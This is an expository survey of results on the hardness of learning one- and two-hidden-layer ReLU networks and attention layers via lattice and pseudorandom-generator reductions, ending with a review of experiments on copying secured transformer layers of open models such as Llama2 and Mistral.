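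Let w = (0.6, 0.8) and γ = 5. For x = (1.2, −0.5), w·x is 0.32 and γ(w·x) is 1.6. An error of 0.01 makes this 1.61, and the observer sees only the fractional part, z = 0.61. For x = (0.3, 1.1), γ(w·x) is 5.3, and with an error of −0.02 the observer sees 0.28. The problem is hard because the whole numbers, 1 and 5, are missing. If the observer saw 1.61 and 5.28 instead, linear regression would quickly find w.

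The solver only has to decide whether the labels follow this formula for some w or are random numbers between 0 and 1, independent of the inputs. Bruna and colleagues proved that if γ is at least 2√d and the error is polynomially small (1/d³, for example), a fast algorithm that decides this noticeably better than guessing would give a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems.

### Short vectors in a lattice

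A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. The vectors (7, 3) and (9, 4) are both longer than 7, but their lattice contains the much shorter vector 4·(7, 3) − 3·(9, 4) = (1, 0). Finding short vectors is easy in two dimensions but appears to be extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions. GapSVP is the problem of deciding whether a lattice's shortest nonzero vector is shorter than a given length or more than α times that length. The best known polynomial-time method, the LLL algorithm of 1982, works only if α is exponential in the dimension. Cryptographers believe no fast algorithm, even a quantum one, works for any α polynomial in the dimension.

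The connection to CLWE uses the dual lattice, which consists of all vectors whose dot product with every lattice vector is a whole number. Suppose we know the point t = u + v, where u is an unknown dual vector and v is an unknown small displacement. For any lattice vector y, y·u is a whole number, so y·t and y·v have the same fractional part. For example, u = (1.5, 2) is a dual vector of the lattice with basis (2, 0) and (0, 1). If v = (0.03, −0.04) and y = (4, 1), then y·t = 8.08 and y·v = 0.08.

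Random lattice vectors y, with a little Gaussian noise added, therefore act as CLWE inputs. Their labels are the fractional parts of y·t, and the hidden vector is v. A CLWE solver can find v and with it the dual vector u. A quantum procedure uses such solutions to produce shorter lattice vectors, and repeating the process produces very short ones. Each round loses a factor of √d, so γ must be at least 2√d to compensate.

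This argument turns even the hardest lattices into CLWE problems with a random direction w, so the hardness doesn't come from a few unusual choices of w.

### From CLWE to a periodic neuron

*On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) studies the target f(x) = φ(γ(w·x)), where φ is a periodic function with period 1. The CLWE label z differs from γ(w·x) + ξ by a whole number, so anyone can compute φ(γ(w·x) + ξ) from z alone, as φ(z).

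Li and colleagues use a triangle wave. It rises from −1/4 to 1/4 as its input goes from −1/4 to 1/4, falls back to −1/4 at 3/4, and repeats. For the CLWE label 0.61, it gives −0.11, while the target's exact output is φ(1.6) = −0.10. The slope is always 1 or −1, so the error in the new label is never larger than ξ.

To solve CLWE, which means distinguishing its labels from random ones, one transforms the labels in this way, runs the learner and tests its student on fresh examples. The student must beat a constant guess if the original labels came from CLWE, because the learner has then received examples of a periodic neuron, but no student can do so if the original labels were random.

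The error in a transformed label depends on the input, because it has the same sign as ξ where the wave rises and the opposite sign where it falls. The theorem of Song and colleagues therefore applies only to learners that tolerate every kind of small error, so it did not rule out a learner for independent Gaussian noise.

Li and colleagues closed the gap by adding independent Gaussian noise to every transformed label. If this noise has standard deviation σ and the original error ξ has a much smaller standard deviation s, any test for telling a label with the error from one without it has an advantage of at most about 0.4·s/σ. With a million examples, σ = 0.01 and s = 10⁻¹⁰, the total advantage is at most about 0.004, so the error hardly affects the learner's chance of success. CLWE is hard for every polynomially small s, so the proof can choose s after fixing the number of examples.

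### Building the wave from ReLUs

A one-hidden-layer ReLU network can approximate any such wave, but the approximation error would also depend on the input and might be too large for the noise to hide. Li and colleagues avoid approximation altogether. A triangle wave consists of straight pieces, and one ReLU can produce each turn. Between −1 and 1, the wave is exactly

ReLU(t + 1) − 2·ReLU(t + ¾) + 2·ReLU(t + ¼) − 2·ReLU(t − ¼) + 2·ReLU(t − ¾) − ReLU(t − 1).

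At t = 0.6, this gives 1.6 − 2.7 + 1.7 − 0.7 = −0.1, the correct value. Outside the interval, the sum is zero. To cover the range from −R to R, the network needs 4R + 2 neurons, two for the ends and one for each of the 4R turns. Setting t = γ(w·x) gives a network with d inputs in which every neuron has the same weight vector γw and only the biases and output weights differ.

The required width depends on how far t typically is from zero. For Gaussian inputs, t has standard deviation γ, so it falls outside the range with probability roughly e^(−R²/(2γ²)). This probability must be smaller than one over any polynomial, because the learner may use any polynomial number of examples. R must therefore grow faster than γ√(log d), and with γ = 2√d, any width that grows faster than √(d log d) is enough. For d = 1,000, γ is about 63. With R = 443, or seven standard deviations, the network has 1,774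 neurons, and the chance that even one of a billion examples falls outside the range is about 0.3%.

### The theorem

Li and colleagues proved that if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn all one-hidden-layer ReLU networks of some width that grows faster than √(d log d), then a polynomial-time quantum algorithm can solve GapSVP for some polynomial α. The result holds when the inputs are standard Gaussian and the labels have independent Gaussian noise of any polynomially small size.

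Here "learns" means only that the student's average squared error is below the variance of f by some polynomially small amount. For the triangle wave the variance is 1/48, or about 0.0208, and no fast learner can guarantee an error as low as 1/48 − 1/d¹⁰ once d is large. The theorem gives no estimate of the computing time for a particular d.

The obstacle is computation rather than a lack of data. For the closely related target cos(2πγ(w·x)), Song and colleagues show that searching a fine grid of directions finds w from about d·log(γ/β) examples, even if every label contains an error of up to a small constant β. But the number of directions in the grid is exponential in d, so the search takes exponential time.

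The Hermite expansion shows why the fast methods of the earlier sections fail. For d = 1,000 and γ = 63, nearly all the variance of cos(2πγ(w·x)) comes from terms of degree close to (2πγ)², or about 158,000. Low-degree terms contribute less than 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the variance. Squaring or otherwise transforming the labels gives another wave with the same period, or a fraction of it, so the low-degree terms stay negligible.

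This is consistent with the theorem of Damian and colleagues that every ReLU network has a generative exponent of at most 2. The network of Li and colleagues is a wave only between −R and R, and its degree-2 signal comes almost entirely from inputs outside that range. Such inputs almost never occur, so the number of examples needed has an enormous constant factor.

Much narrower networks are probably hard to learn too. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) reduces LWE directly to CLWE. It proves that if LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm, CLWE is hard even at frequency d^δ, for any fixed δ > 0. The wave construction also works at these frequencies, so the width can drop to about d^δ. If LWE takes nearly exponential time, as many cryptographers believe, a width slightly above log d is enough. CLWE is not hard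 at much lower frequencies, because Bruna and colleagues give a simple algorithm that solves it at frequency γ in about e^(γ²) steps, which is polynomial when γ is around √(log d).

### Biases, signs and lattices

The construction needs biases. Without them, every neuron whose weight vector is a multiple of w switches at w·x = 0, so any sum of such neurons equals a sum of just two, one for each side. The proof therefore does not show whether signed sums without biases are hard to learn.

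The construction also needs output weights of both signs, because a sum of ReLUs with positive weights is convex and so can't repeatedly rise and fall like a wave. The October 2026 algorithms efficiently learn positive sums without biases.

The hardness also depends on the shared weight vector. As with the alternating-sign network, a small random perturbation of the weights makes the target easy for tensor methods to learn.

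Recent attacks have not broken the lattice assumption. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm that solves some problems on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic symmetry, in quasi-polynomial time. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, says that Anthropic found no better attacks on the mainstream cryptosystems that use unstructured lattices. An algorithm must work on every lattice to solve GapSVP, the problem in the theorem, so an attack that exploits special structure doesn't solve it.

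Gupte and colleagues also prove that a fast CLWE solver would give a fast algorithm for GapSVP on an ordinary computer, so the assumption does not have to involve quantum computers. This result holds only for lattices of dimension about √d.

### Exact labels and lattice reduction

Some of these targets are hard to learn only when there is noise. Song and colleagues prove that without noise, a polynomial-time algorithm recovers the hidden direction w of y = cos(2πγ(w·x)), up to sign, from d + 1 examples.

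With a single input x and an unknown weight v, y = cos(2πvx). Taking the inverse cosine of y and dividing by 2π gives the distance from vx to the nearest whole number. If this distance is 0.3 for x = 1 and 0.25266 for x = 1.4142, then v is a whole number plus or minus 0.3, and 1.4142·v is a whole number plus or minus 0.25266. Of the weights between 0 and 10, only v = 2.3 satisfies both conditions.

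With d inputs, each example leaves a sign and a whole number unknown, and there are too many combinations to try. But any d + 1 input vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the observer can find coefficients λᵢ, not all zero, with λ₁x₁ + … + λ_(d+1)x_(d+1) = 0. The same combination of the numbers γ(w·xᵢ) is also zero, which gives one equation in which known real numbers are multiplied by the unknown signs and whole numbers. The LLL algorithm finds such whole-number coefficients in polynomial time, and the observer can then solve ordinary linear equations for w.

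Small errors in the labels can break the method because it relies on an exact relation between real numbers. In the example with one input, if each distance may be off by 0.01, the weight 3.708 fits as well as 2.3. With more inputs, the number of false relations grows exponentially, and LLL may return one whose coefficients are exponentially larger than the true ones. The labels need enough digits to exclude all the false relations. The proof allows an error of at most e^(−(d log d)³) in each label, which for ten inputs means about 5,300 correct decimal places.

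The triangle wave has the same weakness, since y + ¼ is the distance from γ(w·x) + ¼ to the nearest whole number. The networks that Li and colleagues use are therefore probably easy to learn from exact labels. Whether other one-hidden-layer networks are hard to learn without noise appears to be open. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (2026) shows that networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn even without noise, for inputs on a finite grid.

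Li and colleagues extend their theorem from polynomially small noise to noise of size 2^(−d^η), for any fixed η below 1/2. For d = 10,000 and η = 0.4, that is about 10⁻¹². This version needs somewhat wider networks and the stronger assumption that GapSVP is hard even when α is as large as 2^(d^δ), for a suitable δ below 1.

### Rounded activations

Activations in a language model are far too imprecise for lattice reduction. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so rounding can change a number by about 0.4%. With d = 4,096 inputs, this is larger than 1/d, which is 0.024%.

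Rounding is not the independent Gaussian noise of the theorem, however, and a learner might in principle exploit its regularity.

For the periodic targets, a small change to the proof seems to rule this out. The change is to round the transformed CLWE labels instead of adding Gaussian noise to them. If ξ is much smaller than the gap between neighbouring rounded values, the labels with and without ξ almost always round to the same number. With a gap of 0.001, a million examples and ξ of typical size 10⁻¹¹, the chance that any label differs is below 1%. A fast learner that succeeded with rounded labels would therefore also solve CLWE. This argument covers only the rounding of the final output, but a real block also rounds its intermediate results.

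## What a second hidden layer changes

The one-hidden-layer networks that Li and colleagues proved hard to learn from noisy labels are probably easy to learn from exact ones, because lattice algorithms can use the extra digits. A second hidden layer can prevent this. The first layer can turn each Gaussian input into something very close to a bit, and the second can compute a function of those bits that cryptographers believe no fast algorithm can learn. The extra digits of the label then contain no information about the secret that defines the function.

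### A hard function of bits

The method comes from Daniely and Vardi's *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021). A pseudorandom generator stretches a short string of random bits, the seed, into a longer string that no fast algorithm can distinguish from random bits. The generator is local if each output bit depends on only k seed bits, where k stays fixed as the seed grows. In a design by Oded Goldreich, each output bit has its own public list of k randomly chosen seed positions, and the same rule P computes each output bit from the seed bits at its listed positions.

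One candidate for P splits the k bits into two groups, takes the parity of one group (1 if it contains an odd number of ones) and the majority of the other, and outputs 1 if the two results differ. Suppose the seed is (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), the parity group is positions 2 and 4, and the majority group is positions 5, 1 and 3. The parity of 0 and 1 is 1, and the majority of 0, 1 and 1 is also 1. The two results are equal, so the output is 0.

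Daniely and Vardi assume that for every power s, some local rule stretches N seed bits into Nˢ output bits that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell from random ones with an advantage above 1/3. Nobody has proved this, but Daniely and Vardi report that no known attack breaks the parity-majority rule. The rule's designers conjecture that 10 parity bits and 73 majority bits are enough for N² output bits.

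The generator becomes a learning problem if each list of positions is an input, the output bit is its label, and the seed is the unknown part of the target. As with CLWE, an attacker can then tell whether a string is random by running the learner on part of it and testing the student on the rest, so a fast learner would break the generator.

A small network can compute these labels if the inputs have the right encoding. Daniely and Vardi write a list of positions as k blocks of N bits, where each block has a single 0 at the chosen position and ones elsewhere. With N = 3, the list (2, 3) becomes (1, 0, 1) followed by (1, 1, 0). Suppose the seed is (1, 0, 1). The two chosen seed bits are 0 and 1 exactly when the first block has ones at positions 1 and 3 and the second block has a one at position 2. A neuron can test this by adding those three entries, subtracting 2 and applying ReLU. For the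 list (2, 3) this gives 3 − 2 = 1, and for the list (1, 3) it gives 2 − 2 = 0. A network with one such neuron for each combination of bits on which P equals 1 computes P exactly, and it needs at most 2ᵏ of these neurons.

This already shows that if the width grows with the dimension, however slowly, no fast algorithm for learning one-hidden-layer networks works for every distribution over bit strings. Extending the result to Gaussian inputs requires another step.

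### Lifting the function to Gaussian inputs

The sign of a Gaussian number is a fair random bit, but a ReLU network is continuous and can't jump from 0 to 1 at zero. It can only climb a steep ramp. With a ramp from −0.01 to 0.01, two neurons give

r(t) = 50·ReLU(t + 0.01) − 50·ReLU(t − 0.01),

which is 0 below the ramp, 1 above it and 0.75 at t = 0.005.

With a steeper ramp, fewer inputs have a coordinate on it. If the ramp runs from −10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ and d = 1,000, fewer than one input in a thousand does. But a learner may use any polynomial number of examples, so with weights of polynomial size, some examples will still have a coordinate on the ramp. The attacker has labels only for genuine bits and can't work out what the target would output for a value such as 0.75.

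Daniely and Vardi solve this by erasing the labels on the ramp. Four more neurons per coordinate compute a penalty that is 1 on the ramp, falls to 0 over an equal distance on either side, and stays 0 beyond that. If g is the network that computes the Boolean function and M is the largest value it can take, the lifted target is

F(z) = ReLU(g(r(z₁), …, r(z_d)) − M·(sum of the penalties)).

If any coordinate is on the ramp, the penalty is at least g, so the output is zero. If no coordinate is on the ramp, every r(zⱼ) is a bit. In both cases, replacing each r(zⱼ) with the true sign of zⱼ leaves F(z) unchanged.

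The attacker can therefore convert each example on bits into an example with Gaussian inputs. For each bit, the attacker draws a Gaussian number and makes it positive if the bit is 1 and negative if it is 0. The results are exactly standard Gaussian. The attacker then computes the new label without using the secret, as ReLU(y − M·penalties), where y is the old label. For example, if M = 1, y = 1 and one coordinate is at 0.015, halfway down the side of the penalty, the new label is 0.5.

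For the local generator, each block needs one 0 among its N bits, so the ramp is further out, at the value that a Gaussian number falls below with probability 1/N (about −3.09 for N = 1,000). Another group of neurons sets the output to zero when the bits don't encode a valid list. By a rough calculation, a random input is valid with probability about e^(−k). This fraction stays fixed as N grows, so the theorem holds for large N, but for k = 83 it is about 10⁻³⁶, which is too small for the proof to apply to networks of realistic size.

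The lift adds one row of neurons before the Boolean network and one after it. Since g has one hidden layer, F has three rows of ReLUs, which form two hidden layers and a single output ReLU. That output ReLU has weight 1, so positive output weights do not make these deeper networks easy to learn, although they are enough for the October 2026 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues when there is one hidden layer.

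### Removing the last ReLU

In 2022, Chen and colleagues removed the output ReLU and proved hardness for ordinary networks with two hidden layers. The second hidden layer must then both compute the Boolean function and cancel the output near a ramp. This is possible for functions of the form σ(h), where h is a linear function of the bits that takes only polynomially many whole-number values. Parity is an example, since h can be the number of ones and σ can indicate whether that number is odd.

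For the cancellation, they combine copies of one function ψ in which some of the penalties are replaced by 1. With two penalties s₁ and s₂, the combination is

ψ(s₁, s₂) − ψ(1, s₂) − ψ(s₁, 1) + ψ(1, 1).

If s₁ = 1, the first two terms cancel and so do the last two. The same happens if s₂ = 1. With d penalties, the full formula has 2ᵈ terms. Chen and colleagues use a shorter formula that works when at most m coordinates are on ramps at once, which is overwhelmingly likely even if m grows slowly. The network then has about dᵐ neurons. Adding inputs that the target ignores raises the dimension to dᵐ, so the network's size is polynomial in the new dimension.

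The first theorem covers all statistical query (SQ) algorithms and needs no unproven assumption. To learn these networks to a certain polynomially small squared error, an SQ algorithm needs either more than polynomially many queries or a tolerance smaller than any inverse polynomial. The theorem relies on the known result that learning parities from averages takes about 2ᵈτ² queries of tolerance τ.

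The "cheating" algorithm of Vempala and Wilmes tests half of the possible targets at a time. It fails on lifted networks because they agree with one another on a large share of inputs. For lifted parities, on almost every input, some function in the half being tested gives the same label as the target, so the answer to the algorithm's query is close to 1 whether or not the target is in that half.

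Parities alone are weak evidence of hardness, as Chen and colleagues point out. Someone with exact labels can pick out the examples whose labels reveal the parity, read off the bits, and solve linear equations modulo 2. The paper therefore gives a second construction based on learning with rounding, a relative of learning with errors. The secret is a list w of whole numbers, and the label is w·x modulo q, rounded to one of p levels. With q = 16, p = 4, w = (3, 5) and x = (2, 1), w·x is 11. Multiplying by 4/16 gives 2.75, which rounds to 3. Values of 12 and 13 would also give 3, so the three can't be told apart from the label.

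Rounding replaces noise. It is a fixed function of the input, so the network can compute it and the labels can be exact. The extra digits in exact labels don't help lattice reduction, because each label is the rounded value multiplied by a factor that the observer can already compute from z.

Chen and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time learner for these networks could be used to solve learning with rounding in only slightly more than polynomial time. Several proposed encryption schemes rely on that problem being hard. The evidence that it is hard is somewhat weaker than for learning with errors, because for moduli of polynomial size, the known reductions between the two problems work only if the number of examples is limited in advance.

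The required accuracy is also very high. In this construction, the output is zero unless some coordinate is near a ramp, so a student that always outputs zero already has a tiny error. The theorem rules out only students with a much smaller error. The proof does extend beyond the Gaussian distribution, though, to symmetric distributions with independent coordinates that aren't too concentrated at any point.

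### Choosing the inputs no longer helps enough

An observer who chooses the inputs can copy any ReLU network with one hidden layer in polynomial time. Chen and colleagues show that this fails for deeper networks. They lift a pseudorandom function, which is a Boolean function with a secret key whose outputs look random even to someone who picks the inputs. Someone attacking the pseudorandom function can answer any query to the lifted network at a point z by querying the Boolean function at the signs of z and applying the penalty formula.

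Under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is standard in cryptography, this makes networks with six hidden layers hard to learn, even to a small constant error. Assuming instead that learning with errors is hard gives the same conclusion for some larger, unspecified number of layers. The theorem does not cover two to five hidden layers.

### Whether hard weights are rare accidents

Lifted networks depend on carefully chosen weights, as the hard one-hidden-layer networks do. A small random perturbation of the weights makes the one-hidden-layer networks easy for tensor methods to learn, but Daniely and colleagues proved that depth-3 networks remain hard to learn after such a perturbation. They define depth 3 as two hidden layers and a ReLU on the output. The result also covers three hidden layers with a plain output, and deeper networks, but it does not cover two hidden layers with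 a plain output.

In this smoothed-analysis setting, independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ shifts every weight and bias. If local pseudorandom generators exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the perturbed network, even if its running time is also allowed to grow polynomially with 1/τ.

The proof is difficult because the attacker must produce labels from the perturbed network without knowing the weights that depend on the seed. Daniely and colleagues solve this with safety margins. Each neuron in the second hidden layer tests for one condition under which the network should output zero, such as a coordinate on a ramp. The neuron's input is at most −1 if its condition is absent, and when any condition is present, at least one neuron has an input of 2 or more. The output neuron starts from a bias of 1 and subtracts the outputs of these neurons.

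The noise is small enough to change each neuron's input by at most 0.5 and each weight by at most 0.1. Inactive neurons therefore stay inactive, and active ones still output at least 1.5. Each active neuron subtracts at least 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 from a bias of at most 1.1, so the final ReLU outputs exactly zero. If no neuron is active, the output is exactly the perturbed bias, which the attacker knows, having drawn the noise. The unknown weights therefore never affect the exact value of a label.

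Depth-3 networks are therefore hard to learn even if the smallest singular value of every weight matrix is at least one over a polynomial in d. Tensor decomposition relies on a condition of this kind to learn networks with one hidden layer.

A second theorem covers depth-2 networks, which have one hidden layer and a ReLU on the output. Their inputs are bits with a little Gaussian noise added, and each bit is 0 with probability 1/√d, or 1% for d = 10,000. These networks are hard to learn even when their weights are also perturbed. They don't need an extra layer to produce bits because their inputs are already close to bits. The success of tensor methods on perturbed networks therefore depends on the input distribution as well as the weights, and a secured block's activations are not Gaussian.

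These results show that the hard weights aren't isolated points. But the noise in the proof shrinks like one over a polynomial while some weights grow like a polynomial, so the hard region may still contain only a negligible fraction of the weights that training produces. Much less is known about fully random weights. Chen and colleagues cite two papers with lower bounds for random networks, but they cover only correlational algorithms, binary inputs, and depths that grow faster than the logarithm of the input dimension.

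### Algorithms for deeper networks

Small deep networks can be learned in time polynomial in d. *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2020) gave the first such algorithm for networks of any depth without biases, with Gaussian inputs and exact labels. Let S be the total number of hidden neurons, r the number of input directions the output depends on, and Λ the function's steepest slope.

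The algorithm keeps only examples with large labels. A network without biases outputs zero at the origin, so |y| is at most Λ times the length of x within the r relevant directions. If |y| exceeds Λ√(2r), the square of that length exceeds 2r, which is twice its average over all examples. The average of xxᵀ − I over the kept examples therefore has a large eigenvalue whose eigenvector lies almost entirely within the relevant directions. The algorithm finds the remaining directions one at a time, then searches a grid of small networks that depend only on those directions.

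When the product of the weight matrices' largest singular values is bounded by a constant, the number of examples is

d · e^(O(r³/ε² + rS)),

and the running time grows roughly as d², multiplied by a larger exponential. Doubling d only doubles the number of examples. The exponential factor is prohibitive, however. With two relevant directions, five neurons, ε = 0.1 and a constant of 1 in the exponent, it is about 10³⁵².

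Some dependence on the slope is unavoidable. For example, the three-neuron network

ReLU(x₁ + Λx₂) + ReLU(3x₁ + Λx₂) − 2·ReLU(2x₁ + Λx₂)

is zero except in a thin wedge. With Λ = 1,000, only about one Gaussian input in 1,600 gives a nonzero label.

The algorithm does not contradict the hardness theorems. The lifted networks have biases, and their size grows with d, so a running time exponential in S is not polynomial in d.

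Depth can help when the target has a suitable structure. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) studies data generated by a tree of rules. A label expands into s symbols, each of these expands into s more, and so on for L levels, with m possible rules for each symbol. The learner sees only the label and the final string. Under mild conditions, a network with L layers, trained one layer at a time by gradient descent, needs about mᴸ examples. An earlier conjecture is that shallow networks need m to the power sᴸ. With m = 4, s = 2 and L = 5, these figures are 1,024 and about 2 × 10¹⁹.

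The training works because the label is correlated with the lower-level symbols, so the network can learn something about the bottom level before it learns anything above it. A parity gives no such signal, because it is uncorrelated with any proper subset of its bits. The proof also relies on the network's architecture matching the tree.

### Attention layers

A secured block also contains attention, which mixes information between word positions. An attention head scores how relevant every position is to every other, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, averages the vectors using those weights, and multiplies the result by a matrix. A multi-head layer adds the results of H heads.

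Chen and Li (2024) gave the first guarantee for learning such a layer from random examples, in *Provably learning a multi-head attention layer*. Each input is T vectors of d random signs, and the labels are exact. For a layer with H heads whose hidden matrices satisfy several non-degeneracy conditions, the algorithm needs about (Td)^Θ(H) examples and (Td)^O(H³) steps. Both are polynomial in Td when H is fixed. With T = 100, d = 1,000, eight heads and constants of 1 in the exponents, they are 10⁴⁰ examples and 10²⁵⁶⁰ steps.

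Moment tensors don't seem to help here, because the attention weights combine the positions in a highly nonlinear way. Even a single head can depend on every direction of the input, so there may be no small set of hidden directions to find. Chen and Li instead use the examples to narrow down a convex set that contains the unknown matrices.

Chen and Li also prove that in the worst case, an SQ algorithm needs either d^Ω(H) queries or a tolerance of d^(−Ω(H)), even with only two positions and a constant error. Under a variant of the learning-with-rounding assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm of any kind can learn layers with polynomially many heads. But the hard layers violate the non-degeneracy conditions, so a much faster algorithm may exist for layers that satisfy them. They left open whether an algorithm can learn a full transformer block, which combines attention with a feed-forward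 layer.

### Verdicts by depth

The inputs are Gaussian unless otherwise noted in the first column. "Hard" means no polynomial-time algorithm exists under the stated assumption. A problem that is hard with exact labels is also hard with independent label noise, because a learner given exact labels can add the noise itself.

| Target | Labels | Assumption on weights | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, no biases | exact or noisy | positive output weights | polynomial time |
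| One hidden layer | exact | randomly perturbed | polynomial time |
| One hidden layer | slightly noisy | none | hard if lattice problems are |
| One hidden layer | exact | none | apparently open |
| One hidden layer and output ReLU, inputs close to bits | exact | randomly perturbed | hard if local generators exist |
| Two hidden layers | exact | none | hard for all SQ algorithms, and for every algorithm under learning with rounding |
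| Two hidden layers and output ReLU | exact | randomly perturbed | hard if local generators exist |
| Six hidden layers, inputs chosen by the observer | exact | none | hard under Diffie–Hellman |
| Any depth, no biases | exact | bounded size and slope | polynomial in d, exponential in size and 1/ε |
| Attention layer, inputs of random signs | exact | non-degenerate | polynomial for a fixed number of heads |
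| Attention layer with many heads, inputs of random signs | exact | none | hard under a variant of learning with rounding |

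## What happened when researchers tried to copy secured transformer layers

A secured block usually contains both attention and feed-forward layers, and its weights come from ordinary training rather than an adversary. No theorem covers that case, so the best evidence comes from experiments. Huang and colleagues attacked five open models: Llama2-70B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-2 (2.7 billion weights) and Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion).

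Huang and colleagues trained the attacker's replacement, a randomly initialised block of the same architecture, in three ways. First, they fitted it to the secured block's output vectors, which is the regression problem studied here. Second, they fitted it to the whole model's final outputs while keeping the exposed layers fixed. Third, they retrained the exposed layers as well. Most tests used 51,000 prompts, half from training questions for MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and half from Alpaca, a collection of instructions.

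### The last layer and the first two

The distillation ratio is the copy's benchmark score divided by the original's. If the original answers 80% of the questions correctly and the copy answers 60%, the ratio is 75%. The table gives the ratios for Llama2-70B, which has 80 layers, when the attacker fitted the replacement to the block's outputs.

| Secured part | Common-sense reasoning | Reading | World knowledge | Code and maths | General ability | Average |
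|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 98.8% | 71.2% | 54.2% | 66.3% | 94.1% | 77.4% |
| First two layers | 48.2% | 21.9% | 0% | 0% | 18.5% | 22.4% |
| Whole model | 47.8% | 21.2% | 0% | 0.1% | 18.5% | 22.8% |

The difference in size between the secured blocks does not explain the gap. When two layers were secured at one end or the other and all layers were retrained, the ratio was 74.9% for the last two and 21.7% for the first two. The training method also made little difference. All three methods gave averages of 77% to 78% for the last layer and about 22% for the first two.

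The smaller models showed the same pattern. With the last layer secured, retraining all layers gave ratios of 86.5% for Llama2-7B, 73.7% for Mistral-7B and 88.9% for Phi-2. With the first layer secured (the first two for Phi-2), the ratios were between 22% and 26%. For Phi-1.5, the ratios were calculated from a slightly different average and were 90% with the last two layers secured, 35% with the first two secured and 34% with all layers secured.

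### What a ratio of 22% means

A ratio of 22% overstates how much of the model the attacker recovered, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests. PIQA, one of the reasoning tests, has two possible answers per question, so guessing scores about 50%. With the first two layers of Llama2-70B secured, one copy scored 50.5% on PIQA and the original scored 80.7%, a ratio of 63%. A program that guessed on every multiple-choice test and scored zero on the rest would have an average ratio of about 23% for Llama2-70B and 26% for Llama2-7B. The copies with secured early layers were therefore no better than guessing. Measured from this guessing baseline, the copy of the last layer closed about 71% of the gap to the original.

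The ratio also compares only scores, so a copy can match the original's score while giving different answers. A copy of Llama2-7B reached 110% of the original's score on MMLU, which means it must have answered some questions differently. It probably scored higher because the attacker's prompts included MMLU training questions.

Most importantly, the ratio measures the whole model's performance, not the block's regression error. A replacement for the first layer passes its errors to every later layer, which may magnify them. A score at the guessing level could mean that training failed to fit the block at all, or that it fitted the block well but not accurately enough for the later layers. Measuring the block's average squared error on new text would show which happened.

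### How the result changes with depth

Huang and colleagues also secured one layer at a time at different depths and retrained all layers. The next table numbers layers from 0 and gives results as the ratio of average scores. Guessing gives a ratio of about 31% on Llama2-7B and 27% on Mistral-7B. The second column gives the prediction loss of Llama2-7B when the secured layer has random weights, before any fitting. A model that assigned equal probability to all 32,000 vocabulary entries would have a loss of 10.4.

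| Secured layer | Llama2-7B, loss before fitting | Llama2-7B, ratio | Mistral-7B, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1 | 31% | 26% |
| 16 | 10.4 | 37% | 29% |
| 20 | 8.9 | 51% | 30% |
| 24 | 6.1 | 69% | 42% |
| 28 | 3.4 | 80% | 49% |
| 30 | 3.1 | 86% | 64% |

The ratio for Llama2-7B stayed at the guessing level up to about layer 14 of 32, while Mistral-7B's began to rise clearly only around layer 24. In Phi-2 and Phi-1.5, only the first pair of layers gave this much protection. Securing the second pair instead gave a ratio of 56%. In the much smaller OPT-350M, the middle layers gave the most protection, so the advice to secure early layers doesn't hold for every model.

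The loss before fitting predicts the ratio well in four of the models, with a correlation of −0.8 or stronger, but only weakly in OPT-350M. This suggests that copying explains only part of the success with late layers. A transformer layer adds its result to its input, so much of the information passes through even if the layer's weights are random. With a random layer 30, Llama2-7B still predicts text far better than chance, and the replacement only has to recover the remaining performance. With a random early layer, the model does worse than uniform guessing.

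The ratio also depends on how much of the model is secured. When Huang and colleagues secured only one attention matrix in the first layer of Llama2-7B, the ratio was 85%. It fell to 56% when they secured all four attention matrices, and to 29%, the same as guessing, when they secured the whole layer.

### Whether the attacker had too little data

On Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues increased the number of prompts from 51,000 to 500,000. The ratio rose from 86.5% to 96.9% with the last layer secured, but only from 25.3% to 25.8% with the first. The larger sets added new kinds of material, including maths problems and answers written by GPT-4, so some of the improvement for the last layer may come from more varied data rather than more data.

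This test can't rule out a lack of information as an explanation, because it used the attack that trains on the model's final outputs. If those outputs are text, each word position reveals at most 15 bits. With 100 positions per prompt, 500,000 prompts would give at most 750 million bits, but a layer with about 202 million 16-bit weights contains 3.2 billion bits.

Fitting the block's own outputs provides far more information. Each word position gives 4,096 numbers, so one position from each of the 51,000 prompts gives 209 million, slightly more than the number of weights in the layer. With 100 positions per prompt, there would be about 100 numbers per weight. The copy of the first layer still had a ratio of only 25.0%. Comparing these counts is only a rough guide because many of the numbers may be redundant, but a shortage of recorded numbers is unlikely to explain the result. In Llama2-70B,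 the last layer has as many weights and outputs as each of the first two, and the same set of prompts was enough to copy much of what it does.

### The theorem about early layers

Huang and colleagues support their advice with a theorem about a simplified transformer that has infinitely many layers and no feed-forward layers. Each layer adds a weighted average of all the words' vectors to each word's vector. These averages are more alike than the vectors, so the vectors become relatively more similar with every layer.

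According to the theorem, there is a critical depth, a fixed fraction of the way through the model. If the secured layer comes before that depth and the copier's weights for it come from any continuous probability distribution, then with probability 1 the final vectors at different positions differ only in overall size, so the output no longer differs from word to word. If the secured layer comes later, then for some original models no choice of copied weights causes this collapse on every input.

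The theorem does not show that early layers are hard to copy. Its condition also covers copied weights that differ from the true ones by less than a billionth, so even a nearly perfect copy counts as a failure. The original model also collapses, because its layers do the same averaging. The only exceptions are inputs for which the part shared by all positions cancels exactly. A real transformer has finitely many layers, and its feed-forward layers can push the vectors apart again.

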